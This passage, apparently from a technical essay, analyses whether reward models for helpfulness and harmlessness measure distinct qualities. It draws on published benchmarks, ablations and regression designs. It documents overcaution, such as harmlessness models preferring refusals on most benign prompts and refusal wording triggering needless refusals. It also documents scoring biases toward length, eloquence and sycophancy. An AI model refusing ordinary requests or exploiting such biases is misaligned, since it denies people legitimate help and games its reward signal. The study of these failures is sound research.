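Larger models were much less sensitive to the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their average accuracy over the two label sets rose steeply when a small share of one kind of data was added to the other, and was nearly flat across the rest of the range. Smaller models' accuracy changed more gradually and had a more distinct peak in the middle. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

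Tanwar and Atanasova more recently trained both single-objective and mixed models. Their single-objective models again did very badly on many benchmark pairs for the other objective. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's validation accuracy was about 6 points lower than the average of the two single-objective models at 135 million parameters, 4 points lower at 360 million and 1 point lower at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, and its largest mixed model was about 6 points below the single-objective average. So larger models do not always handle mixed training better, at least among models much smaller than Bai and colleagues' largest.

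A large mixed model could do well on both label sets without having learned two distinct qualities. Bai and colleagues suggest that such models may first classify the conversation and then choose a score according to its type. For example, a model could score refusals higher whenever the user seems to be attacking the assistant and full answers higher otherwise. It would need to detect attacks, but not to assess how much harm a response does.

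Another of their experiments makes this explanation plausible. They measured how far each prompt's internal representation in a language model lay from those of the helpfulness data. With the best model and layer, a random red-teaming prompt lay further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, even though the method had used no red-teaming examples. Giving it ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94% for the largest model. The experiment used language models rather than the mixed reward models, but the two kinds of prompt are clearly easy to tell apart.

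### Llama 2's two reward models

A year later, Meta published results that seem to contradict Anthropic's. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models for training Meta's chat assistant, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and said how strongly they preferred the one they chose. For the safety data, their instructions included focusing on adversarial prompts.

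The table gives each model's accuracy on Meta's labels and on Anthropic's. Clear-cut pairs are those where annotators called their choice "significantly better". The last column takes the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds 50% on the other preference's labels and divides it by the same figure for the model built for those labels.

| Labels | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Ratio of margins |
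|---|---|---|---|
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% | 0.47 |
| Meta helpfulness, clear-cut pairs | 80.7% | 64.6% | 0.48 |
| Meta safety, all pairs | 62.8% | 64.5% | 0.88 |
| Meta safety, clear-cut pairs | 89.9% | 94.3% | 0.90 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% | 0.25 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% | 0.85 |

Every cross-label accuracy is above 50%. The helpfulness model is nearly as accurate as the safety model on safety labels, which looks like a failure of discriminant validity.

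However, the helpfulness model had also learned from safety data. Its training set contained all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety comparisons and open-source data, which included Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Its 62.8% accuracy therefore doesn't show that helpfulness labels alone teach a model to predict safety labels. The safety model was also trained on both kinds of data, about 90% safety and 10% helpfulness. Its smaller share of the other data may explain why its cross-label margins are smaller.

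The safety model's own accuracy of 64.5% is also an average over very different pairs. Its accuracy was 94.3% on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but these made up only 18% of the safety data. It was 56.9% on pairs with two safe responses (47% of the data) and 59.9% on pairs with two unsafe ones (35%). For most pairs, then, annotators must have chosen on some basis other than whether a response was safe, such as the degree of harm, tone or overall quality. If they often chose the better-written response, a helpfulness model could predict many of their choices without measuring safety.

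Touvron and colleagues nevertheless say that the two objectives are in tension, and they illustrate this with two scatter plots in their appendix. The plots show helpfulness scores against safety scores for the safety test set, one for responses that annotators marked safe and the other for those marked unsafe. Some safe responses have a high safety score and a low helpfulness score, such as a refusal to help a car dealer sell cars that don't run (0.95 for safety, 0.20 for helpfulness). Some unsafe responses have a low safety score and a high helpfulness score, such as an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work (0.21 for safety, 0.98 for helpfulness).

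These plots show that the scores can disagree, but not how often. Touvron and colleagues don't report a correlation coefficient. The plots also pool responses to different prompts, so differences between prompts could create or hide a relation between the scores. The Ponzi example is debatable because an encyclopedia might contain a similar explanation, and the low safety score may be due to the subject rather than what the response says about it.

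Two other prompts in the appendix each have several scored responses, from assistants trained with increasing amounts of safety data. In one, the user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. Across six responses, ranging from descriptions of a dish to outright refusals, the safety score rises from 0.53 to 0.92 and the helpfulness score falls from 0.18 to 0.07, a correlation of −0.98. In the other, the user asks the assistant to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and go out for a slice. The scores correlate at +0.77 among the five responses that accept the role, but adding the sixth, which declines, changes the correlation to −0.29.

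Touvron and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, and a dozen responses can't establish a general pattern. But the examples show how two scores could agree on most pairs and still conflict when one response answers and the other refuses. If a test set has few such pairs, the average accuracy will be above 50% and won't reveal the conflict.

### Why one study found opposition and the other overlap

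The training mixtures are probably the main reason. Bai and colleagues found below-chance accuracy only when a model was trained on one kind of comparison alone, and both of Meta's models were trained on a mix. In the large Anthropic models, a small share of the other kind of data was enough to change the result, so the above-chance accuracy of Meta's safety model, which was trained with 10% helpfulness data, is about what one would expect from the earlier experiment.

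Touvron and colleagues also tested an outside model, SteamSHP-XL, which helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the test sets. It shares its name with Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes this dataset as covering helpfulness only. SteamSHP-XL therefore probably learned from helpfulness comparisons alone, and if so, it provides a cleaner cross-label test than either of Meta's models.

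| Labels | SteamSHP-XL | Meta's helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 66.8% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 34.2% | 71.0% |
| Meta safety | 43.8% | 62.8% |

On Anthropic's harmlessness labels, the two models score 71% and 34%, a gap of 37 points. They ranked the same pairs, so the prompts, labels and responses cannot explain the gap. The models differ in size and starting network as well as in training data, but differences in size and starting network alone are unlikely to produce such a large gap when the gap on Anthropic's helpfulness labels is only 5 points.

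The test sets seem to matter too, though less. SteamSHP-XL was below 50% on both sets of safety labels, but about 10 points closer to it on Meta's. Since the model is the same, this difference must come from the pairs or their labels. There are several candidates:

- **How annotators chose.** Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful response and Meta's picked the one they preferred under safety guidelines. Meta also left out every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In some of those pairs, the unsafe response was probably preferable because it was more helpful, so leaving them out removed some of the clearest conflicts between the two qualities.
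- **Quality of the responses.** Meta's annotators compared successive versions of an improving chat assistant. Responses averaged 234 tokens (words or pieces of words) across Meta's data, against 46 in Anthropic's harmlessness data. A longer refusal has room for an explanation and an alternative, so it can be both the safer and the more helpful response.
- **Prompts.** Both companies asked for adversarial prompts, but annotators may have written different proportions of clearly harmful and merely sensitive ones. Neither study reports its cross-label accuracies separately for harmful and benign prompts, so nobody can say how much this matters.

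Training each model only on its own labels would remove the largest of these uncertainties, and testing both models on the same pairs, labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, most of the others.

### Rankings across reward models

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models, some of them general language models acting as judges, on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs built from real users' prompts. Among the ten strongest, the rank correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness results was −0.57, meaning that models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. Zhou and colleagues concluded that it is hard for one model to be good at both.

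The conclusion depends heavily on looking only at the top ten models. Across all 19 models in the results, the rank correlation is positive, at about +0.69 on simple pairs and about +0.55 on the harder version of the test, in which a model has to rank the best response above several worse ones. Weak models such as Llama2-70b-chat are bad at judging both qualities.

Even if skill at judging helpfulness and skill at judging harmlessness were unrelated, they would tend to be negatively correlated among the top ten models by overall score, because a model that is mediocre at one can reach the top ten only if it is very good at the other. The rank correlation of −0.57 is also not statistically significant. With only ten models, it would have to reach about ±0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

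The harmlessness labels also partly reflect helpfulness. GPT-4 produced them, and when two responses were equally harmless, it was supposed to favour the one with more guidance. Some of the language-model judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies, which lowered their harmlessness results regardless of whether they could tell which response was worse.

A correlation across models relates each model's accuracy on helpfulness to its accuracy on harmlessness. Even if it is reliable, it shows only whether models that are good at one task are good at the other. Discriminant validity depends on how the helpfulness and harmlessness scores vary together *across responses*, and that correlation can have the opposite sign.

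For example, suppose ten developers each train a pair of scores that are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1 across responses. If developers with larger networks get higher accuracy on both kinds of label, the two accuracies are positively correlated across developers. Now suppose that each developer's two scores are unrelated across responses, but all ten developers have the same annotation budget. Developers who spend more on helpfulness labels have less to spend on harmlessness labels, so the two accuracies would be negatively correlated across developers.

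## Testing whether both scores track refusal

A negative correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores does not by itself show that both track refusal, because even perfect scores correlate at −√p when a share p of the prompts is harmful. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness-only models had below-chance accuracy on helpfulness labels. This is harder to reconcile with valid scores, but a preference for confused responses would explain it as well as a preference for refusals would. A more direct test is to compare the scores of refusals and answers, separately for harmful and benign prompts.

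When a refusal and an answer to the same prompt are compared, a valid harmlessness score rates the refusal higher if the prompt is harmful and rates neither consistently higher if it is benign. A refusal detector rates the refusal higher in both cases.

### The regression

Let R be 1 if a response refuses and 0 if it answers, and let H be 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is benign. The tester fits

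s = β₀ + β₁R + β₂H + β₃RH + error,

where s is the score. Substituting the values of R and H gives the average score in each case.

| Prompt | Answer | Refusal | Refusal minus answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | β₀ | β₀ + β₁ | β₁ |
| Harmful | β₀ + β₂ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ | β₁ + β₃ |

β₁ is the preference for refusal on benign prompts, and the interaction coefficient β₃ is how much that preference grows when the prompt is harmful. β₂ compares answers to different prompts, so for most reward models it depends on the arbitrary constants in the scores. The tester can ignore β₂ or centre the scores within each prompt. Centring leaves β₁ and β₃ unchanged if every prompt has equal numbers of answers and refusals.

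The invented scores in the crossed test set, where a user asks for a councillor's office or home address, give these coefficients:

| Score | β₁ (benign) | β₁ + β₃ (harmful) | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, meaning doing no harm | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal detector | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, meaning serving the request as made | −2 | −2 | 0 |

If harmlessness instead means refusing when the assistant should and not otherwise, β₁ should be negative, because the score should penalise needless refusals.

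In the helpfulness row, a perfect score has a negative β₁ and a β₃ of zero, but so does a score that only penalises refusals. The regression can detect a bad harmlessness score, but showing that a helpfulness score does more than penalise refusals also requires the poor answers in the crossed test set.

For a model trained on comparisons, the coefficients are in log-odds. If β₁ is 1, the model predicts that about 73% of annotators would pick the refusal of a typical benign request as the more harmless response, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The ratio β₁/(β₁ + β₃) is b from the discussion of correlations, and it is 0 for a perfect harmlessness score and 1 for a refusal detector.

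With one answer and one refusal per prompt, β₁ is the average gap between their scores on benign prompts, and β₃ is the average gap on harmful prompts minus the average gap on benign prompts. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 2, then 50 prompts of each kind give standard errors of about 0.28 for β₁ and 0.40 for β₃. A test set that small could easily miss a moderate preference for refusal.

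### The XSTest results

Tanwar and Atanasova's 54 reward models come closest to providing this test. Eighteen were trained on each half of the Anthropic data and 18 on both halves. Tanwar and Atanasova evaluated all of them on the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model must pick the best of several responses. They counted chat and reasoning tasks as tests of helpfulness and safety tasks as tests of harmlessness.

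*RewardBench* (2024) reports accuracies and does not fit a regression, but its XSTest pairs can provide most of the same information. Its safety section tests whether a model prefers to refuse dangerous requests and avoids refusing harmless ones with similar trigger words. On the 154 harmful XSTest prompts, refusal is the correct choice, so accuracy is the rate at which a model prefers refusal. On the 250 benign prompts, refusal is the wrong choice, so that rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

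| Models trained on | Correct, should refuse | Correct, should answer | Prefer refusal, harmful prompts | Prefer refusal, benign prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 4.4 points |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 2.9 points |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 86.1% | 36.1% | 50.0 points |

The harmlessness-only models behave almost like refusal detectors. They score refusals higher for nearly all harmful requests, but also for 94% of requests that merely contain alarming words. The helpfulness-only models also behave almost like refusal detectors, except that they score refusals lower.

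These accuracies also limit how often the two kinds of model can agree. On benign prompts, both can be right on at most 5.76% of pairs and both wrong on at most 8.64%, so they disagree on at least 85.6%. The same reasoning gives at least 87.2% on harmful prompts, where disagreement is expected. On benign prompts, if no response does harm, a valid harmlessness score should agree with the helpfulness score about half the time by chance. Instead, the two scores rank most benign pairs in opposite order, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

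The difference of 4.4 points does make the harmlessness-only models look slightly worse than they are. A rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that already prefers most refusals has little room to show a stronger preference on harmful prompts. For a rough correction, suppose the gap between the refusal's score and the answer's score is normally distributed across prompts, with the same standard deviation for both kinds of prompt. A rate of 98.7% then means an average gap of 2.22 standard deviations, and 94.2% means 1.58. The regression coefficients, in standard deviations, would be:

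| Models trained on | β₁ (benign) | β₁ + β₃ (harmful) | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 1.58 | 2.22 | 0.64 |
| Helpfulness only | −1.36 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| Both | −0.36 | 1.08 | 1.44 |

By this estimate, the harmlessness-only models respond somewhat to harm, but about 71% of their preference for refusal remains when the prompt is benign. The interaction is still more than twice as large for the mixed models. These figures are approximate because the published rates are averages over 18 models. It would be better to fit the regression to the scores directly.

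RM-Bench gives similar results. The harmlessness-only models preferred refusal on 97.4% of its harmful prompts and 88.4% of its benign ones. The helpfulness-only models preferred it on 8.3% of each, and the mixed models on 84.0% of the harmful prompts and 42.2% of the benign ones. RM-Bench takes its benign prompts from XSTest, so this is not an independent replication.

The way *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made these pairs may also exaggerate the difference between benign and harmful prompts. For benign prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses and was told to be over-cautious in the refusal. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but a smaller model without safety training wrote the answers. A reward model that just gave GPT-4o's writing higher scores would therefore score refusals above answers more often on harmful prompts.

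### Why mixed models separate prompts better but score lower

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that mixed training often lowers accuracy, and the XSTest figures support this. The mixed models are 12.6 points less accurate than the harmlessness-only models on harmful prompts, and 27.5 points less accurate than the helpfulness-only models on benign ones. But averaged over the two kinds of prompt, the mixed models are 75.0% accurate, compared with 52.2% for the harmlessness-only models and 51.4% for the helpfulness-only models.

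Both findings hold because a score can do well on a one-sided test without distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones. If a score ranks the refusal higher at a rate q regardless of the prompt, its accuracy is q on harmful prompts and 1 − q on benign ones, so the average of the two is 50% whatever q is. Such a score can get nearly 100% on one half of the test only by getting nearly 0% on the other. A mixed model that does distinguish the prompts makes some mistakes on each half, so a different specialist scores higher on each.

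Tanwar and Atanasova's measure of *behavioural retention* has the same feature. It is the share of pairs that the mixed model ranks correctly, out of those that at least one of the two specialists ranks correctly. It averages 0.62 on safety tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. On XSTest, this compares the mixed model with a procedure that is given whether each prompt is harmful and uses the right specialist. Working out which prompts are harmful is most of the difficulty, so a retention below 1 doesn't show that mixed training made the score less valid.

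The mixed models' advantage may come from training on both attacks and ordinary requests. The mixed score may be a better overall reward, but because it is a single number, it doesn't measure helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

In the SmolLM2 family, larger mixed models separate harmful prompts from benign ones better, almost entirely because they improve on harmful prompts. From 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the preference for refusal rises from 69.7% to 98.1% on harmful prompts but falls only from 33.9% to 31.9% on benign ones. The largest GPT-2 model does no better than the medium one.

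The success of the mixed models also depends on which harmful prompts and responses the test uses. They preferred refusal only 41.6% of the time on RewardBench's set of dangerous requests. On Do Not Answer, another set of requests that call for refusal, they preferred it 31.2% of the time, less often than on benign XSTest prompts (36.1%). The prompts probably don't explain all of this, because RM-Bench takes some of its harmful prompts from the same sources and the mixed models preferred refusal on 84% of those. The refusals and answers in the two benchmarks have different authors, so how a refusal is written probably matters a lot.

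### Larger public reward models

The full results table in *RewardBench* allows the same calculation for larger models. It includes the separate helpfulness and harmlessness models from the Safe RLHF project, and SteamSHP-XL, which was probably trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

| Model | What its score represents | Prefers refusal, harmful | Prefers refusal, benign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
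| Safe RLHF cost model, 7B | harmlessness | 99.4% | 64.8% | 34.6 points |
| Safe RLHF reward model, 7B | helpfulness | 15.6% | 21.2% | −5.6 points |
| SteamSHP-XL | helpfulness | 20.1% | 12.0% | 8.1 points |
| ArmoRM, 8B | overall preference | 100.0% | 12.8% | 87.2 points |
| Starling-RM, 34B | overall preference | 97.4% | 6.4% | 91.0 points |

The Safe RLHF cost model separates harmful from benign prompts much better than Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models do. It is larger, and its training data include a safe or unsafe label for each response, but it also differs in other ways, so the reason for the improvement isn't clear. It still scores the refusal better on nearly two thirds of the benign prompts, so the problem is probably not confined to very small models or to the Anthropic data.

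ArmoRM and Starling-RM can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones that look similar. But their scores represent overall preference, and the correct choice in these pairs is also the better response overall for both kinds of prompt. A tester would need to test ArmoRM's safety head alone to know whether it can make the same distinction.

### Evidence from neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside their models. They set the activations of the most active 10% of neurons for each objective to zero. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on safety tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5.

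After this change, the harmlessness-only models preferred refusal on 71.2% of harmful XSTest prompts and 67.2% of benign ones, a difference of 4.0 points, compared with 4.4 before. So the neurons seem to contribute to a preference for refusal that hardly depends on the prompt. This evidence is not conclusive, because general damage to a model would also push both rates towards 50%.

Of all the neurons selected for either objective, about half were selected for both. The selected neurons are concentrated in the late layers, which makes some overlap likely, but random draws with the same number of neurons from each layer give only about 30% on the same measure.

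To find out what the shared neurons do, Tanwar and Atanasova copied their activations from each single-objective model into the mixed model. They recorded +1 if the two copies changed the mixed model's accuracy on a task in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on safety tasks and −0.039 on helpfulness tasks, while random neurons averaged +0.375 and +0.088. The opposite effects are clear only on the safety tasks, most of which ask the model to choose between a refusal and an answer.

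All these experiments used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and a single training dataset, in which many of the responses marked as more harmless are nonsensical. The harmlessness-only models may have learned to prefer unhelpful responses in general. On one set of ordinary requests, which pairs a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from a much weaker model, they chose the better response only 17.8% of the time. Refusal is unlikely to explain many of those choices. XSTest refusals are also less informative than the answers, so its pairs can't separate a preference for refusal from a preference for uninformative responses.

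### Refusal wording and the decision to refuse

A harmlessness score may rise because a response withholds information or because it contains a phrase like "I'm sorry, but I can't". Most refusals do both, so comparing them with ordinary answers can't separate the two effects. The tester also needs responses that withhold information without a refusal phrase, and responses that contain the phrase but still provide the information.

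Take the benign request for the councillor's office address. The harmlessness scores below are invented.

| | No refusal phrase | Opens with a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the address | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Withholds the address | 0.4 | 1.3 |

An ordinary refusal scores 1.3 higher than an ordinary answer. The table shows that 0.9 of this comes from the wording and only 0.4 from withholding the address. On this prompt both effects should be zero. If the prompt asked for the councillor's home address, withholding it should raise the score, but the apology still shouldn't, because giving out the home address is just as dangerous with an apology in front of it.

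In the regression, the tester can replace R with two variables, one for the decision and one for the phrase, and let each interact with H. If the phrase's effect depends on whether the response provides the information, the tester also needs to add a term for the combination of decision and phrase. Liu and colleagues' concise, detailed and formatted versions of each response allow a related check because they vary the form of a refusal but not the decision.

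The wording of a response probably affects its scores. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that safety classifiers, which judge whether a response is harmful, can treat refusal wording as a sign that the response is harmless.

The closest test on reward models comes from Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They had GPT-4o write five responses to each request:

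- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that redirects the user to something safer
- partial compliance, which stays general and leaves out anything the user could act on, without saying that it is refusing
- full compliance.

Five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge then scored the responses when the user gave no motive, a benign motive or a malicious one. In one dataset, 45 requests sound harmless until the user gives a malicious motive. For example, a user might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or to rework them to offend people.

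This tests the interaction more cleanly than XSTest because only the motive behind each request changes. Most of the reward models favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign but favoured direct or explained refusals when it was malicious, so they do respond to harm in the context. They were less consistent on 440 requests that sound harmful but can be innocent in context. Two reward models ranked full compliance highest whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower.

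Partial compliance often scored lowest among the ways of declining. It withholds the dangerous details, as a direct refusal does, but lacks the refusal phrase. Its low scores may mean that the reward models give higher scores to explicit refusal wording, or just that they give lower scores to vague responses, since a deliberately incomplete answer is poor in other ways. Zheng and colleagues used scores for overall preference, so a separate harmlessness score might rank partial compliance differently.

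The 480 participants in the same study reacted quite differently. They found partial compliance the most acceptable way of declining. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. But they reacted best to full compliance, even when playing a user with a malicious motive, so their ratings are a reasonable standard for user experience but not for harmlessness.

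### Removing the refusal statement from training data

If wording drives the preference for refusal, changing the wording in the training data should change behaviour on benign prompts. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this on language models in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split each response in a safety-training dataset into a *refusal statement*, such as a stock apology, and a *rationale* that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained models on 256 safety examples containing the statement, the rationale or both, along with 1,024 ordinary examples.

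For example, when asked about blowing up a balloon, the model trained on both parts apologised and refused, apparently because of the words "blow up". The model trained only on rationales explained how to inflate the balloon, but still warned against blowing up a house.

The table shows how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests. The requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are harmful, while those in OKTest and the XSTest prompts used here are benign but sound harmful.

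| Safety responses in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, benign | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Neutral opening and rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Varied refusal statements and rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |

Removing the statement raised compliance with benign XSTest prompts from 39% to 71% and changed compliance with harmful ones little. Mistral-7B's compliance with benign prompts rose from 49% to 75%, but its compliance on MaliciousInstruct also rose, from 0% to 6%. Llama complied with 80% of the benign XSTest prompts when the rationale named the action the user had asked about, compared with 66% when the rationale used general wording such as "this type of query".

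Adding the neutral opening "Thank you for asking!" to every rationale lowered compliance almost as much as adding a refusal statement did. The drop therefore happens at least partly because the safety responses all start the same way, rather than because the opening expresses a refusal. Using 15 different refusal statements helped, but less than removing the statement.

Kim and Kim also added refusal statements only to responses to requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". The model then complied with 72% of benign requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but only about 6 of those 24 points seem specific to the word, because compliance with the same requests also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four.

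None of these models is a reward model. A reward model learns to score refusals rather than write them, and it is also trained on rejected responses, so it might learn that the same phrase can appear in good and bad responses. Kim and Kim's method would still be easy to adapt. A tester could remove refusal statements from the harmlessness comparisons, retrain the reward model and check whether β₁ falls while β₁ + β₃ stays about the same. The test responses should include refusals with and without the statement, since a model trained without such statements might score them unpredictably.

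### The reply that refusal is part of harmlessness

Someone could object that refusal is not a confound, because refusing is how an assistant avoids doing harm. On this view, a harmlessness score that rises with refusal is working properly.

A harmlessness score should track refusal on harmful prompts. If someone wants to frighten a councillor and asks for their home address, declining is the harmless response, and a score that didn't reflect this would be useless. Testers therefore shouldn't force the correlation between harmlessness and refusal to zero across all prompts, because that would remove part of the quality the score should measure.

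The objection is much weaker on benign prompts. Refusing to explain how to kill an enemy in a video game protects nobody. Someone could still define harmlessness as refusing, whatever the prompt, but then it would be close to the opposite of helpfulness and hardly worth measuring separately.

A better version of the objection is that an assistant can't be sure which prompts are benign. A few people who ask for an office address may intend to threaten someone there, so refusing might slightly reduce the expected harm. That could justify slightly preferring refusal on some requests that are nearly always innocent, but it can't easily justify preferring refusal on 94% of the benign XSTest prompts, many of which have no plausible harmful use.

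Testers can allow for uncertain cases by having people rate the risk of answering each prompt, say from 0 to 3, and using that rating instead of the yes-or-no variable H. The average gap between refusal and answer is then β₁ + β₃ × risk, where β₁ is the preference for refusal at zero risk. If the objection is right, β₁ should be near zero and the preference should grow with the risk. If the gap were instead 1.2 at a risk of 0 and 1.8 at a risk of 3, two thirds of the preference for refusal on the riskiest prompts would be unrelated to risk.

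The raters should also consider the risk of refusing. Someone who asks which painkillers are safe to combine may guess if the assistant refuses, and guessing wrong could be dangerous. On that prompt, a valid harmlessness score should be higher for a correct answer than for a refusal.

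## Testing for length, tone and general quality

Besides refusal, the length, positivity and writing quality of a response also affect its reward score. Any of these features could make the helpfulness and harmlessness scores more or less closely related than the two qualities are. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published measurements of how length or tone affects scores from separately trained helpfulness and harmlessness models. Each available study examined a single score, from a model trained on both kinds of comparison or a model of overall preference, so any conclusions about separate models are inferences.

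### How length creates or hides a correlation

Let L be the length of a response, and suppose both scores depend on it:

h = aL + u and s = bL + v,

where u and v are the parts of the helpfulness score h and the harmlessness score s that are uncorrelated with length. Then

Cov(h, s) = ab·Var(L) + Cov(u, v).

If both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores rise with length, length pushes their correlation upward and can hide a real conflict between the two qualities. If the helpfulness score rises with length and the harmlessness score falls, the two scores will correlate negatively even if they have nothing else in common.

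Touvron and colleagues counted an average of 88.4 tokens per response in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 46.4 in its harmlessness data. This difference can't make one reward model favour long responses and the other short ones, because the training loss only compares responses to the same prompt. A model could learn to favour long responses if annotators tended to choose the longer response in each pair, but these averages don't show whether they did, because chosen and rejected responses are counted together.

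Annotators may well have preferred longer responses in the helpfulness data and shorter ones in the harmlessness data. When someone asks for help, a longer response often contains more of it, while in a red-teaming conversation a longer response has more room for something harmful. That would make a positive and b negative. But a refusal that gives reasons is longer than a curt one, and if annotators preferred the reasons, b could be positive. Counting how often they chose the longer response in each set would settle this without training a model.

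The gap in length may also make the harmlessness model's scores for long responses unreliable, because a model trained mostly on responses of a few dozen tokens has to extrapolate when it scores a 300-token answer.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between length and score across 4,000 outputs for a reward model trained on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. The helpfulness set has nearly three times as many comparisons, so this preference for length could come almost entirely from that set. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward when developers trained assistants in three settings. Even a reward based only on length reproduced most of the assistants' improvement.

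### Regressing each score on labelled features

To estimate how much each score depends on length, tone and so on, a tester can label every response for these features and fit the same regression to both scores:

score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error.

Here α is a separate constant for each prompt, and each f is a feature. The features should include independent ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. If the pair of scores is valid, each score has a large coefficient on its matching rating and a small one on the other rating, and length and tone add little to either score.

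In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) fitted this kind of regression to a single score. They distinguish *target features*, which developers want a reward model to learn, from *spoiler features*, which the model learns by accident. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence, sentiment and refusal. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in 160,800 pairs from the Anthropic data. The *imprint* of a feature is its coefficient, the number of points it adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

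They compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier one was trained on summaries and question answering, and the later one on the same data plus the Anthropic data.

| Feature of the response | Imprint, earlier model | Imprint, later model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
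| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

Harmlessness has by far the largest imprint in the later model, so the model seems to have learned roughly what the developers intended from the Anthropic data. But eloquence and a one-step improvement in sentiment together add 1.58 points, more than helpfulness does. Since the later model was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, these figures can't show whether eloquence would raise a separate helpfulness score, a separate harmlessness score or both.

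The regression also leaves out length, which isn't in the full list of features in *SEAL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. Some of the apparent effect of eloquence may therefore be an effect of length. The labels are another weakness. When two other language models labelled 1% of the data, their harmlessness labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of their labels for eloquence and sentiment were uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's.

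### Editing one feature while holding content fixed

Regression has trouble separating features that usually occur together, such as length and detail. Editing only one feature, as in the comparison of reward heads, largely avoids this problem. For example, adding empty sentences to the answer that gives the councillor's office address makes it longer but no more helpful or harmless. If this raises the helpfulness score by 0.4 and lowers the harmlessness score by 0.3, length is making the two scores diverge.

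Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such edits for five features, using 100 queries for each: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions compared were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice was the standard for assessing four reward models and three language-model judges.

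The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models conflicted with people more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

The training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse response had an exaggerated feature. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench hardly changed.

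All of these scores represent overall preference. When helpfulness and harmlessness are scored separately, the right result of an edit can depend on the prompt. If someone wants to make a weapon, making the answer vaguer should lower its helpfulness score and raise its harmlessness score. On a benign prompt, it should usually lower only the helpfulness score.

In a smaller editing test on their later model, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the Anthropic pairs without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong response rose by 10% to 13% when the preferred response became less positive or the rejected one became more positive.

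### Comparing the correlation before and after adjustment

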